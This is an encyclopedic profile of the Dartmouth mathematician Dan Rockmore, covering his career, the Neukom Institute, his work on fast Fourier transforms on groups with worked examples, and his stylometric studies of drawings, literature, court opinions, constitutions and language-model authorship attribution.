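# Dan Rockmore: mathematician, computational scientist and public writer

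## Education and career at Dartmouth and the Santa Fe Institute

Dan Rockmore is a mathematician and computational scientist at Dartmouth College in Hanover, New Hampshire. He holds appointments in mathematics and computer science and directs the college's Neukom Institute for Computational Science, which supports the use of computing in fields from medicine to the arts. He is also an external professor at the Santa Fe Institute, a research center in New Mexico that studies complex systems, such as markets, brains and ecosystems, whose many interacting parts make them hard to predict. For general readers, he has written essays and a book on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and he has co-produced four documentary films.

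Rockmore's research began in pure and applied mathematics, with fast ways of computing Fourier transforms on groups. A Fourier transform rewrites a function or signal as a combination of basic patterns, such as waves of different frequencies. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as rotations of a ball or reorderings of a deck of cards. He later turned to drawings, court opinions, brain-imaging data and personality questionnaires. More recently, he and his colleagues have studied authors' styles with language models, which are programs trained to predict the next piece of a text from what precedes it. A biographical note in Electronic Book Review lists artistic and literary style, models of personality, "the navigation of knowledge spaces" and Fourier transforms among his subjects.

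### From Princeton to Dartmouth

Rockmore studied mathematics at Princeton, where he earned an A.B. in 1984, and at Harvard, where he earned an M.A. in 1986 and a Ph.D. in 1989, according to the Computing Research Association's profile *Daniel Rockmore*. He spent the next two years as a Ritt Assistant Professor in Columbia University's mathematics department. He has worked at Dartmouth since 1991.

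At Harvard, Rockmore found a mentor in Persi Diaconis, a statistician and former professional magician who applied mathematics to questions such as how many shuffles it takes to mix a deck of cards. In *Painting and Numbers*, a short Harvard Magazine profile, Rockmore gave Diaconis part of the credit for his own open-mindedness about subjects: "Persi's never been afraid to use mathematics in all sorts of interesting contexts." Rockmore added that these included contexts where people might not think there was a math problem. One example from his own work is telling an artist's drawings from imitations, a project that grew out of a museum visit.

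In the remark, Rockmore describes an attitude and does not trace any particular project to his mentor. But card shuffling is also closely related to his early technical work. Each shuffle reorders the deck, and the possible reorderings form a group. Diaconis used Fourier analysis on that group to work out how quickly repeated shuffles randomize the cards. A student who wanted to do such calculations on a computer would soon need faster algorithms for them. So Diaconis's example is relevant both to Rockmore's abstract research and to his search for mathematics in museums and libraries.

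In 1995 Rockmore received a Presidential Faculty Fellowship, a five-year White House award for excellence in education and research. According to *Daniel Nahum Rockmore*, his biography from the publisher Penguin, he was one of 15 scientists to receive it that year. He held visiting positions at the National Center for Atmospheric Research, the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and the Santa Fe Institute. At Dartmouth he chaired a department and was for a time the Kemeny Parents Professor of Mathematics.

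The later honors in his CRA profile are all for speaking. He was a Distinguished Lecturer of Sigma Xi, a scientific honor society, from 2005 to 2007, and a visiting lecturer for the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics (SIAM) in 2007–2008. He gave SIAM's I. E. Block Community Lecture in 2008. By then he had a public audience as well as a professional one, since his book on the Riemann hypothesis had come out in 2005.

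### The Neukom Institute

Rockmore directs the Neukom Institute, which owes its existence to William H. Neukom, a lawyer and member of the Dartmouth class of 1964. In 1979 Neukom became a partner in the Seattle law firm of Bill Gates's father, where he took on Microsoft, then a 12-person company, as a client. He joined Microsoft in 1985 and became its first general counsel. According to the Neukom Institute, he built the company's legal department from five people to more than 600. He sat on Dartmouth's board of trustees from 1996 to 2007.

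In March 2004 Neukom pledged $22 million for an institute of computational science. It was the largest gift to an academic program in the college's history, according to *Alum gives $22 mil. for computing ctr* (2004) in The Dartmouth, the student newspaper. Computational science uses mathematical models and computers to study phenomena such as earthquakes and weather. The plan was to combine it with the life sciences, engineering, the earth sciences and psychology. Neukom later said putting some of his Microsoft stock into the field "seemed natural and appropriate."

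John Kemeny and Thomas Kurtz invented the programming language BASIC at Dartmouth in the 1960s, along with a time-sharing system that let many people use one computer at once. Rockmore co-produced *The Birth of BASIC*, a documentary about the language.

Dartmouth took two years to find a director for the Neukom Institute. *UC Irvine's Granger appointed Neukom Institute director* (2006), in The Dartmouth, announced the appointment of Richard Granger, who studied brain circuits as if they were an unfamiliar kind of electronics. He started on July 1, 2006. The institute would work through faculty posts in existing departments, fellowships, student research opportunities and an annual symposium, and would offer no classes of its own.

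Granger was director only briefly. By May 2008 he had resigned and Lindsay Whaley was interim director, according to The Dartmouth's *Granger resignation leaves Neukom intact* (2008). Rockmore had become director by May 2014, when The Dartmouth's *Neukom donation to fund computational sciences program* (2014) cited him in that role. He still held the post on July 3, 2026, according to the Neukom Institute's *Dan Rockmore in The New York Times* (2026), a notice of one of his essays. He had then led the institute for at least twelve of the roughly twenty years it had had a permanent director. The institute's news posts through October 29 of that year did not announce a successor.

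Rockmore's chair, the William H. Neukom 1964 Distinguished Professorship of Computational Science, seems to come with the directorship. Granger held a professorship of almost the same name, and the founding gift endowed the directorship.

The same gift created the Neukom Fellows program, which brings postdoctoral researchers to Dartmouth to do computational work in almost any subject. The program started in 2012 and had appointed 51 fellows across 34 departments, programs and schools by the spring of 2026, according to the Neukom Institute's *Neukom Director Announces Postdoctoral Fellows Class of 2026* (2026). More than 150 people apply each year for an average of three or four places, so roughly one in forty applicants is appointed. These figures are good evidence that young researchers want the fellowships, but they don't measure how much the fellows have changed the departments that hosted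 them.

The institute gives out most of its other money in smaller amounts. Faculty can apply for CompX research grants, help adding computing to a class, and support for working groups that cross departments. Students can compete for research prizes and travel grants, and they also have a Neukom Scholars program. The institute also gives literary awards for speculative fiction and plays, and it ran the creative Turing tests, a competition in which programmers tried to make machines produce art that would pass for human work.

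Neukom and his wife, Sally, twice added to the original endowment. In 2014 he gave $10 million for three new professorships in computational science and a postdoctoral fellowship, which Dartmouth called an academic cluster. Dartmouth matched the gift with $5 million from an anonymous donor's larger gift (Dartmouth 2014). Rockmore said the cluster would integrate and extend the college's existing computational work.

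The second addition, in 2020, funded the Susan and James Wright Center for the Study of Computation and Just Communities, which studies the moral and social problems that computing brings. Business NH Magazine's *Dartmouth Launches Wright Center With $15 Million Gift* put the sum at $15.5 million. The money paid for two professorships, one in computer science and one in the social sciences, whose holder directs the center.

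Neukom died on July 14, 2025. In the Neukom Institute's obituary, *A Beacon for a Better World* (2025), Rockmore remembered his "laser-like attention to language" and said he firmly believed that the liberal arts were the foundation of a meaningful life. That belief helps explain why Neukom, a Microsoft executive, funded the institute rather than a larger computer science department. The institute's *Mission & Overview* states that its main goal is to get students and faculty to bring computational technology into their courses, their scholarship and "most critically into their thinking." Its examples include choreographers who model dance and linguists who model human and animal language, as well as physicists and engineers.

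### The Santa Fe Institute

Rockmore is an external professor at the Santa Fe Institute, which has a small resident faculty and a much larger external one. External professors keep their main posts at other institutions and take part in the institute's research through visits, workshops and joint projects. Rockmore directed the institute's Complex Systems Summer School from 2005 to 2009, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Dan Rockmore*. The school is an intensive course, mainly for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from different fields, who learn a common set of methods. Rockmore also sits on the institute's Science Steering Committee and on the editorial board of its series of primers on complex systems, which Princeton University Press publishes.

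Rockmore's publications also reflect his ties to the Santa Fe Institute. In 2015 he published a paper with Doyne Farmer, a physicist with long ties to the institute, on financial contagion, the spread of losses between institutions that hold the same assets. He wrote another, on how national constitutions borrow from one another and evolve, with a group that included David Krakauer, the institute's president. The institute's press published *Law as Data*, a volume on the computational study of legal texts that he edited with the law professor Michael Livermore. These subjects would not ordinarily belong to a mathematics department, but at Santa Fe they count as one subject because each concerns a system with many interacting parts, and the same mathematics of networks can apply to both banks and constitutions.

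### The deanship and a book about disciplines

Rockmore was Dartmouth's associate dean for the sciences from July 1, 2017 until 2021, while remaining director of the Neukom Institute. He succeeded Elizabeth Smith, who had just become dean of the Faculty of Arts and Sciences. Smith praised his understanding of how mathematics and science fit into a liberal arts curriculum.

In the Neukom Institute's announcement of his appointment, *Dan Rockmore Named Associate Dean of Science Faculty*, Rockmore said that he did not see the science division as "walled off from other disciplines," and that he would look for ways to integrate the sciences on a larger scale than a professor or department chair could. He said scientists and mathematicians should talk to one another, but that their conversation should not become "too hermetic" and should also reach people outside the campus. He thought science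 was under attack in many places, and he hoped to use its strong backing at Dartmouth to build support for it in the media and in local schools.

New deans tend to say such things. Rockmore's words carry more weight than most because he was already acting on them. He had a grant from the National Science Foundation to work with rural libraries across the country, helping librarians set up learning centers for science, technology, engineering and mathematics. And he had just edited *What Are the Arts and Sciences? A Guide for the Curious*, in which 27 members of the Dartmouth faculty explain their disciplines. (Dartmouth's *Daniel Rockmore* dates the book to 2017; the Santa Fe Institute gives 2018.)

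Rockmore organized that book by discipline and asked people who practice each one to explain it to outsiders. An editor who thought the disciplines were out of date could have organized it by problem, such as climate or language. Rockmore's choice suggests that, despite the talk of walls, he wants the departments to remain what they are and become easier for outsiders to understand, which is a more modest aim than merging them.

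It also balances the work of the Neukom Institute, which mostly brings computing into other fields. A mathematician who brings a new tool to art history or law may not know which questions are worth asking there. Rockmore seems aware of this risk. He told Harvard Magazine that his methods for authenticating art should supplement the connoisseur's eye, and called the relation "a symbiosis." In the same article, the art historian Ellen Handy was interested but wanted to see a very large body of data before her profession changed the way it had attributed works for more than a century.

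In 2017, Rockmore also hoped that the faculty would make students think about the ethical and social consequences of scientific work, so that they would keep doing so in their careers. In 2020, while he was still associate dean, the Wright Center brought two endowed professorships on this subject to his institute.

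## Fast Fourier transforms on groups

Rockmore's first research subject was a generalization of the fast Fourier transform (FFT), an algorithm that runs in medical scanners, phones and audio software. The ordinary Fourier transform takes a list of n numbers, such as n samples of a sound, and returns n new numbers that measure how much each of n waves contributes to the list. If the samples are f(0), f(1), up to f(n−1), the contribution of wave number k is

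F(k) = Σ f(j) · e^(2πijk/n), summed over j from 0 to n−1.

The factor e^(2πijk/n) is the complex value of wave k at sample j. Each of the n outputs is a sum of n terms, so computing them directly from the formula takes about n² operations. The FFT produces the same outputs in about n log n operations. James Cooley and John Tukey published it in 1965, but Carl Friedrich Gauss had found the idea long before. Gauss used it to interpolate the orbits of asteroids, according to Malandro and Rockmore's *Fast Fourier Transforms for the Rook Monoid* (2018).

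### Splitting a transform in two

Four numbers, a, b, c and d, are enough to show the saving. The wave factors are 1, i, −1 and −i, where i is the square root of −1. The FFT first computes two transforms of length 2, one on a and c and one on b and d. A transform of length 2 is a sum and a difference, so this step gives a + c, a − c, b + d and b − d.

| Output | By the formula | From the two short transforms |
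|---|---|---|
| F(0) | a + b + c + d | (a + c) + (b + d) |
| F(1) | a + ib − c − id | (a − c) + i(b − d) |
| F(2) | a − b + c − d | (a + c) − (b + d) |
| F(3) | a − ib − c + id | (a − c) − i(b − d) |

The formula takes 12 additions or subtractions. The FFT takes only eight because it uses each short transform's results in two outputs. Four of the eight compute the short transforms, and four combine them.

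A list of eight splits into two lists of four, and so on. If n is a power of 2, there are log₂ n rounds of splitting, with about n additions in each. For a list of about a million numbers (2²⁰), this takes about 21 million additions, while applying the formula directly takes about 1.1 trillion.

### From waves to representations

Waves suit a list of samples because shifting a wave only multiplies it by a number. If a signal repeats after n samples, the shifts by 0, 1, 2 and up to n−1 steps form a group, called the cyclic group of order n. In his survey *Recent Progress and Applications in Group FFTs*, Rockmore treats the ordinary FFT as one commutative case of a "Group FFT", where commutative means that the order of two operations makes no difference. Order does matter for reorderings, so describing everything that their group does requires matrices, not just single numbers.

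A representation ρ of a group G assigns a square matrix ρ(s) to each element s so that ρ(st) = ρ(s)ρ(t), which means that combining two elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. The dimension of ρ is the number of rows in each matrix. A representation is irreducible if no single change of coordinates breaks all its matrices into smaller blocks.

Now let f be a function that gives a number f(s) to each element of the group. Its Fourier transform at ρ is the matrix

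f̂(ρ) = Σ f(s)ρ(s), summed over all s in G.

The full transform has one such matrix for each irreducible representation, where representations that differ only by a change of coordinates count as the same. For a cyclic group, all the matrices are 1 × 1 and the formula becomes the ordinary transform.

By a basic theorem, the squares of the dimensions add up to |G|, the number of elements in the group. A transform therefore turns |G| numbers into |G| matrix entries, and an inversion formula recovers the original numbers. Each entry is a sum of |G| terms, so direct computation takes about |G|² operations (Maslen, Rockmore and Wolff, 2015, *Separation of Variables and the Computation of Fourier Transforms on Finite Groups*).

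### What the transform shows about votes

The six reorderings of three objects form the symmetric group S₃, which has three irreducible representations. The first assigns 1 to every reordering. The second, the sign, assigns +1 to reorderings made of an even number of swaps and −1 to those made of an odd number. The third has dimension 2. If the three objects are the corners of an equilateral triangle, each reordering is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, and the representation assigns it the corresponding 2 × 2 matrix. The squares of the three dimensions, 1, 1 and 4, add up to 6, the number of reorderings.

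Hansen, Koyama and colleagues (2019) give a small example of the two-dimensional part in *Computational Bounds for Doing Harmonic Analysis on Permutation Modules of Finite Groups*. They split a list of three numbers into an average and a remainder. The numbers 10, 6 and 2, for instance, have the average 6 and the remainder 4, 0, −4. Reordering the list rearranges the remainder but doesn't change the average. Because the remainder always adds up to zero, two of its numbers determine the third.

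A ranked ballot is a reordering of the candidates, and an election is a function f on the group of these reorderings, where f(s) is the number of people who voted for ranking s. Suppose each of two elections has 60 voters, who rank candidates A, B and C.

| Ballot | Sign | Votes in election 1 | Votes in election 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | +1 | 20 | 10 |
| B, C, A | +1 | 20 | 10 |
| C, A, B | +1 | 20 | 10 |
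| A, C, B | −1 | 0 | 10 |
| B, A, C | −1 | 0 | 10 |
| C, B, A | −1 | 0 | 10 |

The first representation gives the number of ballots, which is 60 in both elections. The four entries of the 2 × 2 matrix measure how unevenly the candidates are spread over first, second and third place. They are all zero in both elections because each candidate comes first on 20 ballots, second on 20 and third on 20. Only the sign component differs, at 60 for election 1 and 0 for election 2. In election 1, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 40 votes to 20, a cycle that the place counts don't show. The sign component is the sum of these three margins.

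More candidates allow more kinds of pattern. Hansen and colleagues discuss surveys in which people pick their k favorite items from a longer list. The pieces of the transform then summarize the popularity of single items, pairs, and larger sets up to size k, and can reveal relationships among the items.

Voters often leave part of the ballot blank. In the American Psychological Association's presidential election of 1980, which Rockmore's mentor Diaconis analyzed with these methods, only a third of voters ranked every candidate. Malandro and Rockmore proposed treating complete and partial rankings as one dataset. For four candidates there are 24 complete rankings, but 209 rankings if blanks are allowed. The larger collection, which mathematicians call the rook monoid, is not a group because no operation can restore a missing rank. Malandro and Rockmore found two fast algorithms for the rook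 monoid, the first FFTs on a system of this kind that is not a group.

### Separation of variables

The need for a fast algorithm grows with the number of candidates. Ten candidates can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, and computing the Fourier transform directly takes about 13 trillion operations. Diaconis and Rockmore did early work on this problem in *Efficient computation of the Fourier transform on finite groups* (1990). A recent survey, *Quantum Fourier transform toolbox* (2026), traces fast transforms on finite groups to their paper and earlier work by Thomas Beth and Michael Clausen.

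The method starts like the ordinary FFT, by splitting the group. Choose a smaller group H inside G. Every element s of G is then a product yh, where h belongs to H and y comes from a short list of representatives. Since ρ(yh) = ρ(y)ρ(h), the transform becomes

Σ f(s)ρ(s) = Σ ρ(y) [ Σ f(yh)ρ(h) ],

with the outer sum over y and the inner sum over h. Each bracket is a Fourier transform on H. If H contains a smaller group in turn, the brackets can be split again, and so on down a chain of subgroups. The split of a, b, c and d above is the same calculation for a cyclic group.

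For the six ballots, the fast algorithm pairs those that differ only by a swap of the top two places (ABC with BAC, ACB with CAB, and BCA with CBA) and computes the sum and difference of each pair's vote counts. The first representation uses only the three sums, and the sign representation uses only the three differences. In coordinates suited to the subgroup, one column of the 2 × 2 matrix uses only the sums and the other only the differences. Each sum or difference is therefore used in three of the six outputs but computed only once, which reduces the number of additions from 30 to 18.

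In larger groups, multiplying by the matrices ρ(y) takes up most of the computation. Maslen and Rockmore (1997), in *Separation of variables and the computation of Fourier transforms on finite groups*, reduced this work by factoring the elements y as well. Separating variables has a similar effect in school algebra, where computing ab + ac + db + dc takes four multiplications but the equivalent (a + d)(b + c) takes only one.

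For reorderings, the factors are swaps of neighbors. Moving an object from first place to fifth, for example, takes four swaps. Swapping two neighbors does not change the order of the objects before them, so in coordinates adapted to the chain of subgroups, most entries of the swap's matrix are zero. The algorithm multiplies by these matrices one at a time. When several terms have the same remaining factors, it adds the terms first and then multiplies the sum by those factors.

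Maslen, Rockmore and Sarah Wolff used Bratteli diagrams to count the remaining operations. A Bratteli diagram has one level for each group in the chain, with one point for each of that group's irreducible representations. Lines between levels show which representations of the smaller group appear in those of the larger one. In the diagram for S₃, the numbers of paths from the starting point to the three final points are 1, 2 and 1, which are the dimensions of the irreducible representations. Each matrix entry corresponds to a pair of paths with the same endpoint, and there are 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 such pairs. Two factors contribute to a product only where their paths fit together, so counting operations reduces to counting how often certain small patterns occur in the diagram.

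### How many operations remain

For the symmetric group Sₙ, the group of reorderings of n objects, separation of variables recovers an algorithm that Maslen published in 1998. The algorithm needs at most ¾n(n−1) multiplications and as many additions per group element. For ten objects, that is a total of about 245 million multiplications, about 50,000 times fewer than the direct method needs.

The 2015 paper improved the bounds for several other families of groups. One is Bₙ, the group of all ways to reorder n cards and turn any of them over. Going from n−1 cards to n adds at most 4n−3 multiplications per element, so the total per element is at most 1 + 5 + 9 + … + (4n−3) = n(2n−1).

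The results are weaker for GLₙ(q), the group of invertible n × n matrices with entries from a finite number system of q elements. The bound is roughly 4ⁿ⁻¹qⁿ operations per element, which is far below the group's size of about q to the power n² but still grows exponentially with n. Maslen, Rockmore and Wolff (2016), in *The Efficient Computation of Fourier Transforms on Semisimple Algebras*, describe the usual standard for high efficiency as |G| times a fixed power of log |G|. Mathematicians conjecture that every finite group meets this standard, and by 2016 they had proved it for commutative groups, symmetric groups and a few other families.

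All these bounds count only arithmetic and assume that the matrices are already known in suitable coordinates. Such coordinates always exist, but Malandro and Rockmore warn that writing them down explicitly is often hard.

The 2016 paper also extended the method from groups to semisimple algebras. An algebra is a system whose elements one can add, scale and multiply, and it is semisimple if it breaks up completely into blocks of matrices. Every finite group gives rise to such an algebra, but there are many others. The Brauer algebra, for instance, consists of combinations of diagrams with n dots above and n dots below, in which a line joins each dot to exactly one other. Stacking two diagrams multiplies them. A diagram whose lines all run from top to bottom is a reordering of the n dots, but no diagram can undo one that joins two dots in the same row, so the diagrams don't form a group.

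Chains of these algebras also have Bratteli diagrams, so most of the argument carries over. The authors wanted to use the work to study a random walk on the Birman–Murakami–Wenzl algebra, which is related to the Brauer algebra. They proved the same bound for both. The Temperley–Lieb algebra in the table below allows only diagrams without crossing lines.

| System | Operations per element, directly (n = 10) | Bound per element | Bound for n = 10 |
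|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric group Sₙ | 3,628,800 | ¾n(n−1) | 67.5 |
| Cards with two sides, Bₙ | 3,715,891,200 | n(2n−1) | 190 |
| Brauer algebra | 654,729,075 | 4n² − n + 4 | 394 |
| Temperley–Lieb algebra | 16,796 | (n³ + 9n² + 8n − 12)/6 | 328 |

The bounds can be useless in small cases. For the Temperley–Lieb algebra with n = 5, the formula gives an upper bound of 63 operations per element, while the direct method needs only 42.

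### The ordinary transform in 2026

While Rockmore and others extended the FFT to new groups, the original algorithm's n log n running time went unbeaten for six decades, and nobody knew whether it was the best possible. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that beats it. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, listed it among the results he would follow most closely. The new running time is n(log n)^(1 − ε), where ε is 10⁻¹³ according to Cook (2026) in *Faster Fourier Transform*. Leaving constants aside, the algorithm would halve the work only once log n reached 2 to the power of ten trillion. Cook called the result amazing but of no practical value for now, and wondered whether the tiny improvement would grow.

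Within seven weeks, on November 24, OpenAI proved that the Fourier transform needs about n√(log n) steps, as Andreas Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*. The theorem concerns linear circuits, in which each step forms a weighted sum of two numbers already available. At least a constant times n√(log n) steps are necessary, and n(log n)^(½+ε) steps are enough for any ε above zero. The proof checker Lean has verified both bounds.

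The lower bound is the more surprising half. All earlier proofs that n log n steps were necessary restricted the circuits. Jacques Morgenstern's 1973 proof, for instance, allowed no weight larger than 1 in absolute value. OpenAI's proof allows any weights. It shows that a circuit that was too small would split the Fourier matrix into a highly repetitive (low-rank) part and a part with few nonzero entries, and that no such split exists.

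Maier points out that engineers will notice little of this. With a million samples, replacing log n by its square root shrinks that factor from about 20 to about 4.5, so the saving could be at most four- or fivefold, before counting the unknown constants. The model also leaves out the time spent moving data in memory, which accounts for most of the running time of real FFT programs.

The November theorem covers every finite commutative group, but symmetric groups on three or more objects are not commutative, so it does not improve the bounds for ranked votes. A companion result does affect some noncommutative groups. For groups of matrices such as GLₙ(q), another family of algorithms relies mainly on matrix multiplication and takes about |G|^(ω/2) operations. Here ω is the exponent of matrix multiplication, meaning that multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n^ω steps. In October, OpenAI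 lowered the best known upper bound on ω from about 2.37 to 9/4, which reduced the operation count for these groups from roughly |G|^1.19 to |G|^1.125. In November it proved that ω is exactly 9/4. Faster matrix multiplication therefore cannot improve these algorithms further, and meeting the conjectured standard for such groups will require a different idea.

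## Measuring style in paintings, books and law

The waves in an ordinary Fourier transform run through the whole signal. For pictures, researchers often prefer wavelets, short waves that each cover a small patch and so also show where a pattern occurs. In 2004, Rockmore used wavelets to compare drawings. That study and his later ones on texts belong to stylometry, the statistical measurement of style. Its premise is that artists and writers have habits they hardly notice, and that these habits leave measurable traces in their work.

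### Drawings by Bruegel

At the Metropolitan Museum in New York, a curator explained to Rockmore how Pieter Bruegel the Elder drew scenery differently from his imitators, according to Harvard Magazine. Rockmore thought statistical analysis of digital images might detect the same differences. He and two Dartmouth colleagues tested the idea on 13 drawings that had all once been attributed to Bruegel. Experts accept eight as his and now consider the other five imitations.

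In *A digital technique for art authentication* (2004), Lyu, Rockmore and Farid scanned slides of the drawings, removed the color and cut the central part of each into 64 squares. They then used wavelets to measure how strongly each square varied vertically, horizontally and diagonally at three scales, and condensed the measurements into 72 numbers per square. Half the numbers describe how the measurements are distributed, and half describe how far each measurement differs from the value predicted from its neighbors. Each drawing thus becomes a cloud of 64 points in 72-dimensional space, and similar drawings should have clouds that lie close together.

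After the researchers reduced the distances between drawings to a three-dimensional map, all eight Bruegels lay within 0.90 units of their common center, and the nearest imitation was 1.33 units away. But they had calculated that center from drawings they already knew to be genuine, so the result shows that the two groups differ. Judging a drawing nobody has classified is harder than showing that difference.

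They also compared the six faces in a *Madonna with Child* attributed to the Renaissance painter Perugino, whose apprentices probably did much of the work. Three faces resembled one another, and the other three differed from them and from each other, which suggests at least four painters. Some art historians had reached the same conclusion. According to Scientific American's *Digital Analysis "Fingerprints" Artists*, the researchers had not yet worked out which features of an image made the 72 numbers differ.

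The 2004 paper compared its method with the statistical study of texts. One of its examples was the disputed fifteenth book in the *Wizard of Oz* series, which Rockmore returned to 21 years later.

### The style of a time in literature

Function words, such as "the," "of" and "that," are usually treated as a text's equivalent of pen strokes. Writers need them whatever the subject and seldom think about them. "Content-free words are indicative of writing style," Rockmore told New Scientist, as quoted in Dartmouth's *Formula Follows the Evolution of Writing Styles (NewScientist)* (2012). The article was about a study of 7,733 English-language works written since 1550.

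*Quantitative Patterns of Stylistic Influence in the Evolution of Literature* (Hughes, Foti and colleagues, 2012) compared how authors used function words in texts from Project Gutenberg, a free digital library. It found that authors wrote most like their contemporaries, which the paper calls a "style of a time." The influence of earlier writers faded over time, and it faded faster for modern authors. Within a period, writers in different fields had different styles.

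The measurements show only similarity, so "influence" is an interpretation. Two novelists of 1890 could write alike without having read each other if they had grown up with the same newspapers and schoolbooks. The word "modern" could also mislead. Project Gutenberg mostly holds books that are out of copyright, so the study offers little evidence about novelists of the past several decades.

A period can develop its own style even if no author changes how they write, because new authors keep replacing old ones. In *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?*, Sobchuk and Beheim (2025) studied changes in the topics of more than 23,000 works of English-language fiction and found that turnover among authors mattered more than change during their careers. If function words follow the same pattern, new styles come mainly from new writers.

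### Law as data

Legislatures, agencies and judges make law by writing, so legal texts suit this kind of counting unusually well. Researchers call the computational study of large collections of such texts "law as data". Rockmore and Livermore's book of that name grew out of a Santa Fe working group and appeared in May 2019, according to SFI Press' *‘Law as Data’ explores radical leap for legal analysis*. SFI Press' *Law as Data* lists 17 chapters, three of them co-written by Rockmore, on subjects such as California parole hearings, public comments on regulations and the prediction of lawsuits.

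The Supreme Court shows why lawyers might want the help. Livermore estimated that reading all its decisions, at one opinion an hour, would take about 12 years of full-time work (Dartmouth (2015)). Carlson, Livermore and Rockmore (2016), in *A Quantitative Analysis of Writing Style on the U.S. Supreme Court*, had a computer go through 25,407 decisions from 1792 to 2008. For each justice it counted 307 function words and converted the counts into shares that add up to one. The authors then compared justices by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of shares, P, departs from another, Q:

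KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) · log(P(w)/Q(w)), summed over the words w.

Suppose the list had only two words, "the" and "I." One justice uses them equally often, and another uses "the" three times as often as "I." With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.144 in one direction and 0.131 in the other. It would be zero if both justices used the words in the same proportions. The researchers averaged the two directions, which here gives about 0.137, and converted the result into a similarity score between zero and one.

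Justices on the Court also tended to write like their contemporaries. Similarity fell by roughly 4–5 percent for each year that separated two justices. But time explained only 18 percent of the variation between pairs of justices, so individual style could account for much of the rest.

The authors next looked for causes inside the Court. Justices whom later courts often cite had no particular influence on later style, and the differences between Republican and Democratic appointees seemed to reflect when they served. Law clerks did appear to matter. As their role grew, each justice's style varied more from year to year, while the Court's writing within a given year became more uniform. One would expect this pattern if young lawyers draft many of the opinions and soon move on. But much else about the Court changed over the same decades, so the authors' description of their evidence as "evocative"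 seems about right.

They were even more cautious about a simpler measure, a "friendliness score" calculated for each justice by subtracting the share of negative words from the share of positive ones. The scores declined clearly over two centuries, but the authors warned that a text that reads as friendly in one period may read as nasty in another. The growing number of dissents may also explain part of the decline.

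### Borrowing between constitutions

In *The Cultural Evolution of National Constitutions* (2017), Rockmore, Fang and colleagues instead discarded the function words and kept the rest. They divided 591 national constitutions into blocks of about 500 words. A program called a topic model then found 100 topics, which are groups of words that tend to occur together. An expert in constitutional law gave the topics names such as "general rights" and "separation of powers."

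If two constitutions use a topic heavily, the later one may have borrowed it from the earlier. A second program searched for the network of borrowings that best fitted the order in which the topics appeared. On average, a constitution had about nine "parents" in this network. The number of descendants was much less even, as most constitutions had fewer than ten and a few early ones had many. This pattern fits a process in which texts that have already served as models are more likely to do so again.

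Paraguay's constitution of 1813 had the most descendants, with 70, compared with 20 for the United States constitution of 1789. Rockmore and his coauthors were surprised at first, but noted that Paraguay's was the first constitution in Latin America after Spain's liberal constitution of 1812, and that the region has since written many. Its leading topic also consists of generic legal terms, so they judged its influence "more formal than substantive." They had a similar doubt about Micronesia's constitution of 1990. Its 24 descendants may really belong to the American text, which Micronesia's drafters followed closely. The method finds similarities in a plausible order, but the researchers acknowledge that it does not show how influence passed from one text to another.

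### Legal meaning and legal decisions

Word counts are good at showing which texts resemble each other and when a vocabulary spread, but poor at showing what a text requires. "The contract is valid" and "The contract is not valid" differ by one function word, and a long opinion would have almost the same stylistic fingerprint whichever sentence it ended with. Counting content words doesn't solve the problem. The Soviet constitution of 1936 listed many rights that the state never put into practice, and a topic model doesn't distinguish them from rights that courts enforce.

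Language models handle the word "not" far better, and some judges and scholars have begun to ask them what disputed terms in contracts and statutes mean. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue that the models are not yet fit for this work. They describe a reliability gap, where small changes to the question, the model or its settings can reverse an answer, and an epistemic gap, where even a stable answer may not measure how the relevant community understands the words. People also accept a judge's ruling partly because it was reached by reasoning from the sources, and a language model can produce a persuasive opinion without that reasoning.

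Their argument is about deciding cases, while Rockmore's studies of courts and constitutions describe patterns across thousands of texts. Scholars who doubt the finding about clerks can count the words again, and no lawsuit depends on the result. This distinction matters more for predictive tools that courts or lawyers might use, which Rockmore has warned could entrench existing biases (Newswise).

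### One language model per author

Unlike a count of function words, a language model takes word order into account, because it predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. In October 2025 Rockmore and four Dartmouth colleagues used language models to identify authors. They reasoned that a model trained only on Jane Austen should predict an Austen novel outside its training data better than it predicts one by Dickens.

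*A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (Stropkay, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses cross-entropy loss to measure how well a model predicts text. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability p to the token that comes next. The loss is the average of −log p over the text, so a lower loss means better prediction. With natural logarithms, a loss of 3.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about one in twenty.

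The eight authors were Austen, L. Frank Baum, Charles Dickens, F. Scott Fitzgerald, Herman Melville, Ruth Plumly Thompson, Mark Twain and H. G. Wells. For each, the researchers set aside one book at random and trained a small version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, on passages from the author's other books. They trained each model from scratch, so it was exposed to only one author's English. Every model was trained on 643,041 tokens, the number in Fitzgerald's collection without its longest book. Training continued until the loss on the training text fell to 3.0. The researchers repeated the procedure with ten random seeds, which changed the book set aside and the passages used for training.

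In every run, the model trained on the right author had the lowest loss on the book set aside, so every attribution was correct. Eight authors and ten seeds make 80 tests, but they were not fully independent. The collection has only six books by Twain, so some must have served as the test book more than once. The Twain model needed 77 rounds of training before its loss was clearly lower on Twain's writing than on other authors', while the other models needed one or two.

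### From losses to distances

The losses also give a measure of how far apart two authors are. The following figures are invented.

| | Model trained on A | Model trained on B | Model trained on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book by A | 4.2 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| Book by B | 4.9 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Book by C | 4.5 | 4.9 | 4.3 |

To attribute a book, one looks along its row for the lowest loss. Here each book goes to its own author. For the distance between authors i and j, write Lⱼ(i) for the loss of the model trained on j when it reads i. Then

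d(i, j) = ½ [(Lⱼ(i) − Lⱼ(j)) + (Lᵢ(j) − Lᵢ(i))].

For A and B this is ½ [(4.8 − 4.0) + (4.9 − 4.2)] = 0.75. For A and C it is ½ [(4.4 − 4.3) + (4.5 − 4.2)] = 0.20, so A writes much more like C than like B. Subtracting each model's loss on its own author corrects for some authors being harder to predict than others.

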